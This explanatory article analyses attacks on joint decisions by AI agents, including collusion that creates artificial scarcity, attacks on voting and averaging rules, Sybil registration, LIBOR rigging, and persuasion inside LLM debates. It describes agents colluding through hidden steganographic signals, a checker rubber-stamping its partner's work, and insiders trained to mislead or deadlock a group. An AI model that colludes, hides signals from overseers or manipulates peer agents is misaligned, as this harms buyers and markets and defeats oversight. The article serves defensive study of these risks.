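# Coordination attacks on joint decisions by AI agents, and artificial scarcity in supply chains

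## What it means to attack a joint decision among AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, taking actions with little human direction at each step. When several agents settle something together, such as a price, a delivery date or a forecast, they make a joint decision, which may also affect people outside the group. Such a decision can do harm in three ways. One or a few members can corrupt it, all the members can agree to benefit themselves at the expense of outsiders, or the agents' reactions to one another can produce a harmful result that nobody planned. Research on the subject draws on computer security, which has mostly studied corrupt members, and on economics, which has mostly studied cartels, in which all the members collude. Protections developed in one field often do nothing against the problem studied in the other.

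### Agents, groups and consensus

Most of the agents discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), which takes text as input and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes how such an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (for example, by sending a message or placing an order), and the outcome goes back to the model as input for planning the next step. This loop lets an agent change course in response to what other agents do.

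A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that communicate or act on a shared environment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) counts agents as interacting when one changes an environment that another responds to, and adds that each may hold private information. Two purchasing agents that draw on the same warehouse therefore form a multi-agent system even if they never communicate.

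Agents can reach a joint decision in several ways. In a vote, each agent picks an option, and a rule such as simple majority determines the winner. In averaging, each submits a number and a formula combines them. In a negotiation, the agents exchange offers until all of them accept one. These three procedures are meant to produce a consensus, which is the single value or choice that a group settles on under a stated rule. In a market, each agent places its own orders and the price follows from the total, so the agents share an outcome that nobody has formally agreed to.

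Firms in a supply chain usually have to reach consensus despite wanting different things. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf et al., 2024) defines consensus-seeking as interaction among parties with different beliefs and goals who share an interest in reaching agreement. Its standard example is demand planning, in which firms along the chain agree on how much to order. If they fail to agree, small changes in demand can cause large swings in production, because fluctuations in orders grow as they pass from retailer to factory (the bullwhip effect). The paper proposes that LLM agents take over the routine part of these talks, and tests the idea in a simulation of restocking in which each firm sees only part of the chain.

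Failure to agree is the main danger for firms at successive stages of a supply chain, since most of them bear the resulting waste. Rivals that sell the same product to the same customers, however, can do damage by agreeing.

### Five suppliers and one figure

Suppose five firms make the same electronic component. Each has an agent, and before every quarter the five agents must agree on how many units will be available. Each agent knows its own firm's stock and schedule, has partial data on the others, and submits an estimate of the total. A rule combines the five estimates into one published figure. Buyers rely on this figure when they set their own production, sign contracts and decide whether to look for a substitute part. The five firms can actually deliver about 100,000 units.

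The table shows some possible rounds with made-up numbers, in thousands of units. The mean is the ordinary average, and the median is the middle value when the five estimates are sorted.

| What happens | Estimates submitted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 98, 100, 100, 101, 103 | 100.4 | 100 |
| One supplier falsifies | 40, 100, 100, 101, 103 | 88.8 | 100 |
| All five agree to understate | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 |
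| Four agree, one refuses | 70, 70, 70, 70, 100 | 76 | 70 |
| All five drift downwards | 69.8 from each | 69.8 | 69.8 |

The supplier that submits 40,000 may hold a large stock and hope that worried buyers will pay more for it. That would be a consensus attack, which is deliberate conduct by one or more agents, or by someone steering them, that blocks or falsifies a group's decision. The attacker can target validity, the requirement that the agreed value be legitimate, or liveness, the requirement that the group reach a decision at all. An agent attacks liveness if it rejects every draft until the quarter has begun, which leaves the buyers with no figure to plan by.

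When all five settle on 70,000, they are colluding, which means coordinating in a way that benefits the members at others' expense and breaks the rules or purpose of the system. Buyers then leave about 30,000 deliverable units out of their plans, and if the firms sell no more than they announced, the price of the remaining units rises.

The drift can happen without any agent lying or making a deal. Suppose each of the five agents has instructions never to promise more than its firm can deliver, and plays safe by submitting 5 percent less than the last agreed figure. After seven rounds, a starting figure of 100,000 falls to 100,000 × 0.95⁷, or about 69,800. This is emergent harm, which arises from the interaction of agents when none of them had instructions to cause it. Buyers who look only at the published figure could hardly tell whether it fell because of drift or a deal.

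In each of these cases the buyers may face artificial scarcity, a shortage caused by withholding, hoarding or misreporting supply that would otherwise have been available to them. If a fire had cut the firms' real capacity to 70,000 units, the same published figure would be true and the shortage genuine. Overuse also causes genuine shortage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports on GovSim, a benchmark in which LLM agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapse only 54 percent of the time. After a fishery collapses, the agents cannot quickly restore the supply by changing their policy, whereas the firms could release the missing 30,000 components from warehouses or make them with idle capacity.

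### Why fault tolerance does not protect the buyers

In computer science, a Byzantine agent is a group member that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying. The honest agents do not know which members are Byzantine. Fault tolerance is the set of techniques that keep a group's decision sound despite such members. Schroeder de Witt traces the work on Byzantine faults to a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues and treats it as a foundation of distributed security. He notes, however, that nobody yet knows how much such protection reduces performance when agents converse freely in natural language.

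The median in the table is a simple form of this protection. One supplier's false estimate lowers the mean by more than 11,000 units but does not change the median. As with every guarantee of this kind, there is a limit: the median is certain to stay within the range of the honest members' estimates only while dishonest members make up less than a certain share of the group.

The guarantee does not protect the buyers if all five members collude, whether or not the colluders count as Byzantine. If all five are Byzantine, there are no honest estimates for the median to fall among. If none is, because each submitted a number on time and accepted the outcome, the guarantee holds in full and the published figure is still 70,000. Fault tolerance ensures that the group's output is related to its members' inputs, but the buyers need the published figure to reflect what is in the warehouses.

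In the fourth row of the table, four suppliers collude and one submits the honest figure of 100,000. This raises the mean slightly, to 76,000, but leaves the median unchanged. Using the median protected the buyers when only one supplier lied, but here it prevents the one honest supplier from affecting the result.

All this follows from the purpose of the technique, which is to protect a group from its deviant members, assuming that the group as a whole wants a correct result. It was never meant to protect outsiders from the group. Reid and colleagues point out that in most of the failures they catalogue, the organisation that deployed the agent suffers and so has a reason to prevent them. When pricing agents collude, that organisation typically gains, while consumers and the integrity of the market are harmed. They therefore want a platform's shared rules to make safeguards compulsory. That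 can work where somebody other than the sellers writes the rules. Five suppliers that run their own forecasting scheme have no such outsider, so their buyers would need an independent check on the estimates themselves, such as an audit of stock.

Taking the median also does not help against drift, because no estimate stands out from the rest. Banning private messages among the suppliers would not stop it either, because the agents need only the last published figure to keep lowering the next one.

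### Explicit, tacit and emergent coordination

Collusion is explicit when it rests on communication or agreement, and tacit when it arises from each party's reactions to the others' visible behaviour. In the explicit version of the example, the agents exchange messages and agree on 70,000. In a tacit version, they exchange no messages. Each agent keeps its estimate low because it has observed that its firm earned more in quarters with a low figure, and that when a supplier raised its estimate, the others responded by flooding the market.

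*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and adds secrecy to the definition of collusion. Reid and colleagues also list steganographic collusion, in which agents hide signals in their choice of words or in the size and timing of bids. It counts as explicit collusion here because the agents still communicate, although a person reading their messages might not notice the signals.

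"Tacit" describes how agents coordinate and "emergent" describes how the harm arises, so the two can overlap. Agents that learn by trial and error that holding back is profitable, without being told to do it, collude tacitly and also produce emergent harm. The downward drift is emergent but not collusive, because the suppliers lose sales by it. If they had reliable data on capacity, they would have good reason to correct the figure, whereas colluding firms would want to leave it as it is.

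A group can also coordinate deliberately without a leader. Ren and colleagues simulated a social network and an online marketplace, by default with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. Malicious agents that coordinated with one another did more damage than those directed by a leader agent, and the researchers attributed the difference to the leaderless agents' more varied behaviour. But the researchers had assigned the harmful goal to all the malicious agents, and they mostly used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment is therefore evidence about styles of coordination, not about whether agents with ordinary commercial goals would start to collude.

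The distinctions are less firm for machines than for people. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents may communicate very differently from humans, and that two agents' decisions can match because of a common cause, without any communication between them. They also find it hard to say that simple trading software intends to collude, and warn that existing law may not cover all collusive behaviour by AI systems. Reid and colleagues use words such as "collude" and "negotiate" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent. Under that usage, whether the five agents collude depends on what they do to the figure and to the buyers, and on the rules of the scheme.

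### How published risk lists place these cases

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation among them is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically in markets, and the definition includes cases the systems' developers never intended.

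The agreement among all five suppliers is clearly collusion. The supplier that lies alone is harder to classify. Its motives suggest conflict, but if it gains exactly what the others lose, the outcome does not meet the definition of conflict. The lie was possible because only the supplier knows its own stock, and the taxonomy lists this information asymmetry as a risk factor. The drift resembles miscoordination to the extent that all five suppliers want an accurate forecast. It also matches another risk factor, feedback among systems that adapt to one another.

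An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how agents that each behave sensibly can fail together. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it would occur today.

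OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists ten core risks of AI agents in version 0.8 of AIVSS, its system for scoring how severe such risks are. Two of its entries are directly relevant to the five suppliers. "Harmful collaboration" means that many agents, each following safe and valid instructions, interact in unexpected ways and cause damage, which is a fair description of the drift. OWASP files this entry under cascading failures, which is odd because it otherwise defines that heading by a security compromise that spreads from one agent to others, and the drift involves no compromise. "Coordination protocol manipulation", filed under the exploitation of multi-agent systems, means that an adversary subverts the mechanism that organises the agents' work, for instance by inserting unauthorised tasks or synchronising agents for misuse. This entry would cover someone who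 tampered with the rule for combining the five estimates, but not a supplier that submits a false number through the proper channel, since that leaves the mechanism intact.

Neither entry describes five agents that agree, with their owners' approval, to mislead the buyers. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) found a similar gap in a separate OWASP document. They judged that it only partly covers "emergent collusion", in which agents reinforce each other's outputs for mutual gain. Their example is a checking agent that approves whatever its partner produces because approval keeps both agents' success rates high. There is no intruder in this case, and the guide's warnings about the loss of trust between agents do not apply because the problem is that the two agents cooperate too closely.

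### How far agents negotiate in practice

As of mid-2026, the five-supplier scheme is well ahead of ordinary commercial practice. Reid and colleagues, whose report the Australian government commissioned, consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. They found two dominant uses. Internally, agents help staff with work that a person or a program can check, such as writing code. Externally, firms deploy narrowly limited agents that process documents or answer customers' questions. Systems of agents designed to coordinate were rare, apart from coding tools that hand subtasks to several agents at once. In customer-service systems with more than one agent, one usually passed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time. Manufacturing and logistics are not among the sectors listed, so applying these findings to supply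 chains is an extrapolation.

Jannelli and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that multi-agent systems built on LLMs had not yet reached industrial use in supply chains. In their account, earlier software agents failed to catch on because they required expertise and carefully prepared data, and because every partner firm had to adopt the same protocols. LLMs lower those barriers because firms can instruct them in plain language, and an LLM agent can deal with a human at a company that has no agent. This is a reason to expect adoption, but the case study behind it is a simulation.

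Automated bidding is already routine in some markets. Reid and colleagues mention Tesla's Autobidder, which operates at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, and advertising auctions in which competing firms' software places bids within milliseconds. The Meta and Google advertising systems they describe set bids and budgets on their own but do not yet use LLM-based agents.

The evidence Reid and colleagues cite for collusion between LLM-based agents comes from simulation, and their field evidence concerns older software. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36 percent in local markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit channel of communication. Hammond and colleagues, who describe the same market, put the rise at 28 percent where there were two competitors. The stations charged more for fuel that was available,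 so the petrol data don't show whether deployed agents have ever coordinated to hold goods back.

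## Voting and averaging rules, and how many dishonest agents each can bear

The damage a dishonest agent can do to a joint decision depends on the rule that combines the members' inputs. Under some rules, a single false report can push the result almost anywhere, while others prevent this until about half the members lie. A rule's breakdown threshold is the smallest number of false reports that can push the result as far as the liars like. Fewer liars can still move the result slightly, and in the rigging of the LIBOR interest rate, a well-documented human case, small shifts were worth millions.

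### Averages

Suppose the five suppliers honestly report 98, 100, 100, 102 and 105 thousand units. The mean is 101 and the median is 100. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Discarding one at each end leaves 100, 100 and 102, which average 100.7. The table shows how the results change as the suppliers with the highest figures switch, one at a time, to reporting 55.

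| False reports | All reports, sorted | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98, 100, 100, 102, 105 | 101 | 100.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 55, 98, 100, 100, 102 | 91 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 55, 55, 98, 100, 100 | 81.6 | 84.3 | 98 |
| 3 | 55, 55, 55, 98, 100 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 55 |

The mean has a breakdown threshold of one. Each false report moves it by a fifth of the size of the lie, so the only limit is how big a lie the publisher will accept. The supplier that should report 105 can lower the mean only to 80, by reporting zero, but it could raise the mean to 280 by claiming a million units. A publisher that knows the size of each factory can refuse such claims, which makes the mean safer than its threshold suggests.

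A trimmed mean can tolerate as many liars as the number of reports it discards at each end. Any report below the lowest honest one must be false, so if there are no more liars than reports discarded at the bottom, all of those false reports are removed. The same holds at the top, so the result stays within the range of the honest reports. In the example, the second liar exceeds this limit, and the result falls from 99.3 to 84.3. With three liars, the trimmed mean is lower than the ordinary mean because it now discards an honest report of 100 as an outlier.

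The median is the most extreme form of trimming because it discards everything except the middle report. It stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half the members lie. With five suppliers, it tolerates two liars, but three can set the result. Its drawback is that it also discards honest outliers. If one supplier opens a new plant and truthfully reports 200, the published figure stays at 100.

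Suppliers can also do harm by not reporting. If the publisher waits for all five reports, any one supplier can block the figure. A deadline prevents this, but the figure then rests on fewer reports.

### Votes and leaders

In a majority vote, an option wins if it gets more than half the votes. The number of liars needed to swing the result depends on how much the honest members agree. In a group of nine, one liar decides the vote if the eight honest members split evenly, but it takes five liars if the honest members all agree.

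Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, did not regard this as a serious weakness. They argued that a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal members are almost evenly divided, and that neither option could then be called bad. This argument is reasonable for matters of judgement but less convincing when the question has a right answer, such as whether a batch of components is defective, because honest agents may split evenly for lack of information.

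Requiring two-thirds of the votes makes false decisions harder to pass, but it also makes decisions easier to block. If a decision needs *q* votes out of *n*, then *q* dishonest agents can pass anything without help, and *n* − *q* + 1 can stop everything by withholding their votes. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. The figures for a group of 100 agents are as follows.

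| Votes required | Dishonest agents needed to pass a false decision alone | Dishonest agents needed to block every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (51) | 51 | 50 |
| Two-thirds (67) | 67 | 34 |
| Unanimity (100) | 100 | 1 |

An attack on validity makes a group pass a false decision, and an attack on liveness keeps it from deciding at all. The group needs a rule that protects both, since always republishing last quarter's figure would secure only liveness, and never publishing anything would secure only validity. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 of 100 agents can block every proposal by voting against it, without offering a believable alternative, because the other 66 are one vote short. The five suppliers would need four votes under this rule, so any two of them could block the figure.

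In the simplest arrangement, a single leader proposes a result. If the others have to accept it, one dishonest leader can falsify the decision, so groups of language-model agents commonly add a vote. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes two such systems. BlockAgents requires a majority after several rounds of debate, and Trusted MultiLLMN requires two-thirds of the votes, weighted by each agent's reputation. If the vote fails, a new leader starts the process again.

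Voting makes a false proposal harder to pass, but every dishonest leader still causes a failed attempt. Each attempt is slow because the agents have to run their language models again. If leadership rotates in a fixed order, *f* dishonest agents can waste at most *f* attempts in a row. Jo also points out that a vote on a single proposal can approve a mediocre answer even when another agent has a better one.

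Jo's alternative has no leader. Several agents answer at the same time, and a separate group of agents scores each answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of scores. Like the ordinary median, it tolerates dishonest scorers as long as they make up less than half the group.

### Agreement without a trusted collector

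The calculations above assume that one trusted party receives every report. Often there is no such party, so the agents message one another and each calculate the result. A dishonest agent can then send different reports to different members. If the supplier that should report 105 sends 55 to one rival and 105 to another, the first calculates a mean of 91 and the second a mean of 101, and the group no longer has a single figure.

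Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out when a group can prevent this. They required all honest members to end up with the same list of reported values, with each honest member's value recorded correctly. A liar's entry can be anything, as long as it is the same on every honest member's list. Honest members who then apply the same formula to their lists get the same result. They proved that a group of *n* members can guarantee matching lists against *f* liars only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

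The case of three members shows why. Suppose supplier C tells supplier A that it has 100 units, while supplier B tells A that C said 70. A knows that somebody is lying, but not who. If C is honest, A must record 100, because the rule has to record an honest member's report correctly. If C is the liar and sent 70 to B, A has received the same messages and so records 100 again. By the same reasoning, B records 70. The two honest suppliers then have different figures for C, and Pease and colleagues proved that no number of further messages can rule this out.

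Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger groups by contradiction. Suppose six agents had a method that withstood two liars. Three agents could then each simulate two of the six, and the method would let the three withstand one liar, which is impossible. The same limit applies to approximate agreement. Generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two-thirds of the group to be loyal.

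With a fourth member, the honest suppliers can outvote the liar. In the first round, every supplier sends its figure to the other three. In the second, each passes on what it heard. Every honest supplier now has three versions of each rival's figure, and it records the version that appears at least twice, or a blank if all three differ. An honest supplier's figure arrives correctly from that supplier and from the other honest one, so the correct version has a majority whatever the liar passes on. If the liar sent 55, 70 and 105 to the three honest suppliers, each of them ends up with all three numbers and records a blank.

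Withstanding *f* liars takes *f* + 1 rounds, and the number of messages rises steeply as *f* grows. Under the method that Lamport and colleagues describe, a group of four with one liar needs nine messages to agree on one member's report, while a group of seven with two liars needs 156.

The proof also explains the appeal of two-thirds votes. Suppose a group of 3*f* + 1 members includes *f* liars and needs 2*f* + 1 votes for a decision. Any two sets of 2*f* + 1 voters share at least *f* + 1 members, at least one of whom is honest and will not vote for two conflicting results. The honest members are also just enough to pass a decision without the liars' votes, but with one more liar in their place, the group can deadlock.

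Both papers show that, with digital signatures, a group can keep its lists matched against any number of liars. A signature is a piece of data that only the sender can produce and anyone can check, so a liar can't misquote an honest member. In the three-supplier case, A and B show each other the signed messages they received from C. Both now hold C's signature on 100 and on 70, which proves that C is lying, and both apply the same fixed rule for choosing an entry.

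Lamport's later comment on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* gives a stricter figure of 2*f* + 1 members with signatures. The figure is probably stricter because, even once members hold matching lists, the group must still draw a sound result from them. A majority vote or median does that only when honest reports outnumber false ones.

A signature proves who sent a figure, not that the figure is true, so C can still sign 70 while holding 100.

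### One party posing as many

Every threshold so far depends on the number of members, and Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. In a Sybil attack, one party breaks this assumption by joining under many names. Suppose four honest suppliers share a forecasting scheme with one dishonest firm, and the scheme lets anyone register an agent. If the firm registers two agents, the group has six members. Without signed messages, that is too few to guarantee agreement when two of them lie. If the firm registers five, it controls more than half of the nine members and can set the median by itself.

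Software agents make this attack cheap, since a firm can run another copy for little more than the cost of computing. Signatures don't prevent it, because one firm can create as many signing keys as it wants. The scheme has to tie each vote to something hard to multiply, such as a registered company or a share of verified production capacity. The reputation weights in Trusted MultiLLMN offer similar protection by giving newcomers little influence, but an attacker could still behave well long enough to build up reputation under several names.

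Fixed membership prevents the crude version of the attack, but a party can also gain several votes by influencing other members, as traders in the banking industry did for years.

### How traders rigged LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a benchmark interest rate that set the payments on loans and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, here an interest rate). Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), described the system in two penalty notices. Its *Final Notice* (2012) to the Swiss bank UBS put the value of transactions tied to LIBOR at $500 trillion or more.

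Each working day, selected banks submitted the rate at which they thought they could borrow from other banks just before 11:00 London time. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) to the British bank Barclays sets out the formula. Until February 2011, the panel for the US dollar rate had 16 banks. The calculation discarded the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. The submissions were estimates, not records of actual loans, so a slightly false one was hard to disprove.

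This trimmed mean keeps the result within the range of the honest submissions as long as no more than four banks lie. That guarantee was of little use against traders who wanted to move the rate by only a basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point. Suppose the 16 banks' honest submissions are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16 basis points above some base. The formula averages the submissions from 5 to 12 and gives 8.5. If the bank at 12 submits 0 instead, the formula discards the 0, but the 4 that it would otherwise have discarded replaces the 12 in the average. The result falls by a full basis point, to 7.5.

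If the banks at 9, 10 and 11 do the same, the result falls to 4.5. A fifth liar would put a false number into the average itself, and the group could then lower the rate as far as it dared. The UBS notice states more generally that, because of the averaging, the risk of manipulation was greater when more than one bank's submission was false.

Traders at Barclays understood how the formula worked, and in early 2006 two of them asked for submissions extreme enough to get the bank "kicked out" of the average. The FSA counted at least 173 requests from derivatives traders to the bank's dollar-rate submitters between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 requests with the bank's submissions and found that about 70 percent of the submissions were consistent with the requests.

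The coordination at UBS was much more extensive. Between 2005 and 2010, its traders made more than 800 documented requests to colleagues about the yen rate. One trader also made more than 80 requests to traders at four other panel banks. He offered favours in return and sometimes arranged trades that gave the other side the same interest in the outcome.

UBS traders also sent more than 1,000 requests to brokers who arranged deals between banks. These brokers circulated daily suggestions of where the rates would settle, and some panel banks at times copied them. At the traders' request, brokers altered the suggestions, made fake bids and displayed false prices on their screens. A bank that relied on this information could submit a false rate in good faith, so counting dishonest panel members would have understated how many submissions were corrupt.

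The traders kept their lies small. In 2007, a UBS manager refused to submit a rate seven basis points from the truth because he feared UBS would be banned, but the bank still submitted a rate two basis points below his unbiased estimate. In June 2009, each basis point was worth $2 million on the trader's positions. That summer, he planned to hold the six-month yen rate up and then bring it down. UBS and another bank would move their submissions from the top of the panel to the bottom, while a third bank kept its submission high until the end of July.

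Regulators differed on how much they could show about the published rate. The FSA wrote of a risk of manipulation. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (2012), found that UBS had at times succeeded in manipulating the yen rate, colluding with at least four other banks and getting help from at least five brokerage firms or brokers. The CFTC found that Barclays had attempted manipulation and made false reports. UBS paid £160 million to the FSA and $700 million to the CFTC, and Barclays paid them £59.5 million and $200 million. Both banks settled, so the findings come from investigations, not trials.

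Some false submissions had nothing to do with trading profits. During the financial crisis, journalists treated a high submission as a sign that a bank was in trouble. UBS managers told submitters to err on the low side, and later to stay in the middle of the panel. Barclays staff believed that other banks were submitting rates that were too low. If many banks shift their submissions in the same direction to protect their reputations, trimming cannot correct the average, just as the median could not correct the five suppliers' downward drift.

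### Why language-model agents strain the assumptions

The guarantees for voting and averaging hold only if the number of dishonest agents stays within a bound that the designers must choose before the decision begins. With AI agents, that number may grow while the group is working, so a group that starts with one dishonest member may end with four. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to others that trust it.

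The classical results also assume that honest members are predictable. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting makes a computer system reliable only if all the working processors produce the same output from the same input. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two honest agents can read the same data and give different answers. Even when they agree, one may write "about 100,000 units" and the other "a normal quarter", and a program that counts identical answers will treat these as different. Jo requires only that honest answers do not stray too far from a probability distribution, but someone has to know that distribution.

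The two difficulties are connected, because an honest agent that makes a mistake can look like a liar. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as Byzantine if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers. In its method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards up to *F* of those it rates below its own. The designers must set *F* in advance. If it is too low, bad answers get through, and if it is too high, the agents may discard good ones. The method also depends on how well the agents judge answers, since an agent that cannot recognise a false claim will not discard it.

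Ordinary mistakes can quickly use up a group's margin for dishonest members. Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, a group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine members. Suppose one member is malicious and each of the other six has a 10 percent chance of making a serious error on a given question. The chance that at least two of the six err, which takes the group past its limit, is 1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 11 percent. This assumes that the errors are independent. If all six run on the same model and misread the same document, they can all fail at once.

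## How a few agents sway a group of language models

The thresholds for votes and averages assume that each member settles on an input before the rule combines them, but groups of language models usually talk first. In multi-agent debate, which is common, each agent gives an answer, reads the others' answers and reasons, and revises its own over several rounds. An attacker can then change the honest members' inputs as well as its own. Counting dishonest members doesn't measure this influence, because an honest agent that believes a false figure will report it in good faith, as some LIBOR banks could when brokers fed them false suggestions.

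### Repeated averaging

The simplest model of such a discussion is the DeGroot model. In every round, each agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates it sees, including its own. Suppose the agents of four honest suppliers each start with an estimate of 100 thousand units, a fifth agent repeats 55 thousand in every round, and the honest agents weigh all five estimates equally. After one round, each honest agent's estimate is (4 × 100 + 55) / 5 = 91 thousand. Each round changes an honest estimate of *x* thousand to (4*x* + 55) / 5 thousand, which is 0.8 times as far from 55 thousand, so after *t* rounds the estimate is 55 + 45 × 0.8ᵗ thousand.

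| Rounds of discussion | Four honest agents, one attacker | 99 honest agents, one attacker | Four anchored honest agents, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 99.6 | 92.8 |
| 3 | 78.0 | 98.7 | 85.2 |
| 5 | 69.7 | 97.8 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 59.8 | 95.7 | 80.2 |

A publisher that takes the median before the discussion gets 100. After ten rounds of discussion the median is 59.8, even though four of the five members are honest. A larger group only slows the attacker down. With 99 honest agents, the gap between their numbers and the attacker's shrinks by 1 percent a round, so it takes 69 rounds to halve, but it still tends to zero.

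*Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media* (2025) gives a general condition for this result. It uses the table of weights that the agents give one another, without the stubborn agent's row and column. If the largest eigenvalue of this smaller table is below 1 in magnitude, the other agents' average beliefs converge to a fixed limit. In the five-agent example, this eigenvalue is 0.8, the factor by which the gap shrinks. The condition fails if some agents never hear from the stubborn one, even indirectly.

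Unequal weights can speed up the attack. If the honest agents give the attacker half of the total weight, perhaps because they take it for an expert, they fall to 60.6 in three rounds. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related effect among honest agents whose first estimates contain independent errors. These errors increasingly cancel out as the group grows if all agents have equal influence, but not if a few agents hold most of it.

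The last column of the table uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each agent keeps giving some weight to its first estimate. Here the honest agents give 20 percent of the weight to that estimate and 80 percent to the group average. They settle at 80 halfway through the discussion, whereas without the weight on their first estimates they would have moved almost to 55 by the end. However, an honest agent that starts with a mistake also keeps part of it.

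Simulated dialogues suggest that language models often behave roughly this way. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that groups of identical agents followed DeGroot averaging almost perfectly, although agents running Mistral Large fitted it worst. Groups can also drift without an attacker, because a belief may shift slightly when one agent puts it into words and another reads them. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured these shifts and found, for instance, that Llama agents' beliefs moved uniformly downwards. In groups that only averaged, such errors built up into a confident but wrong consensus, while anchored groups stayed much closer to the correct value.

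Averaging describes how agents respond to a stated position better than how they respond to a new argument. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that neither model allows an opinion to leave the range of the starting opinions. A discussion can move opinions outside that range, for example when one agent reports that a factory has burned down. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) considers homophily, the tendency of agents to give more weight to opinions close to their own. An attacker facing such agents might do better to start at 95 and lead them down in small steps than to insist on 55.

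### Yielding and persuasion

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have changed its mind or only its stated answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models and found that agents that had given in still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. A stated consensus can therefore overstate how far the agents agree. In the same experiment, hiding an agent's own earlier answer from it raised the rate at which the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8 to 89 percent. Keeping that answer in view is a simple way to make an agent less likely to give in, though the size of the effect may differ in other models.

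Agents sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 exam questions, and the researchers studied the questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. The agent's answer was stable when it reconsidered alone in only 3,277 of these pairs, and the strict measure of conformity uses only those. A raw count of changed answers would therefore exaggerate the group's influence.

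Debate can do harm even when every member is honest. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate sometimes produced worse answers than a single agent working alone, and that adding a weak agent sometimes made a strong one's results worse. Dissent offers some protection. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which a single correct dissenter made agents much less likely to yield, so an attacker has a reason to discredit dissenters early.

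A skilled persuader can do far more damage than a stubborn agent. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), honest debaters answered 68.9 percent of questions correctly without an attack and 25.4 percent when one member was an insider trained to mislead them. The attack also worked on five of six other models tested as the honest agents, failing only on Gemma-3-12B. The insider did the most harm when it was connected to every honest agent, and had no effect at the end of a chain, where it was connected to only one.

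### A number game that ends in deadlock

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested a very simple form of agreement. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no preference about which number wins. In every round, all agents send one another a number and a short justification, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. A consensus is valid only if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

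When everyone is honest, a fixed rule such as "adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round" would solve this game every time, but the language models reached a valid consensus in only 41.6 percent of runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Across both models, groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3 percent. Telling the agents that some members might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, even though none were.

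The researchers then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of attackers. The success rate collapsed with even one attacker. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number, so the attack damaged liveness far more than validity.

The attackers had no formal veto, because the eight honest agents always had enough votes to end the game. Stopping took six votes in a group of nine with one attacker, and eight votes in a group of twelve with four. But with three or four attackers, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so a single doubtful one could keep the game going. The attackers also could not send different messages to different members, which removes the difficulty behind the 3*f* + 1 limit. They could succeed only by keeping the honest agents' numbers apart or by making them doubt that they had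 agreed.

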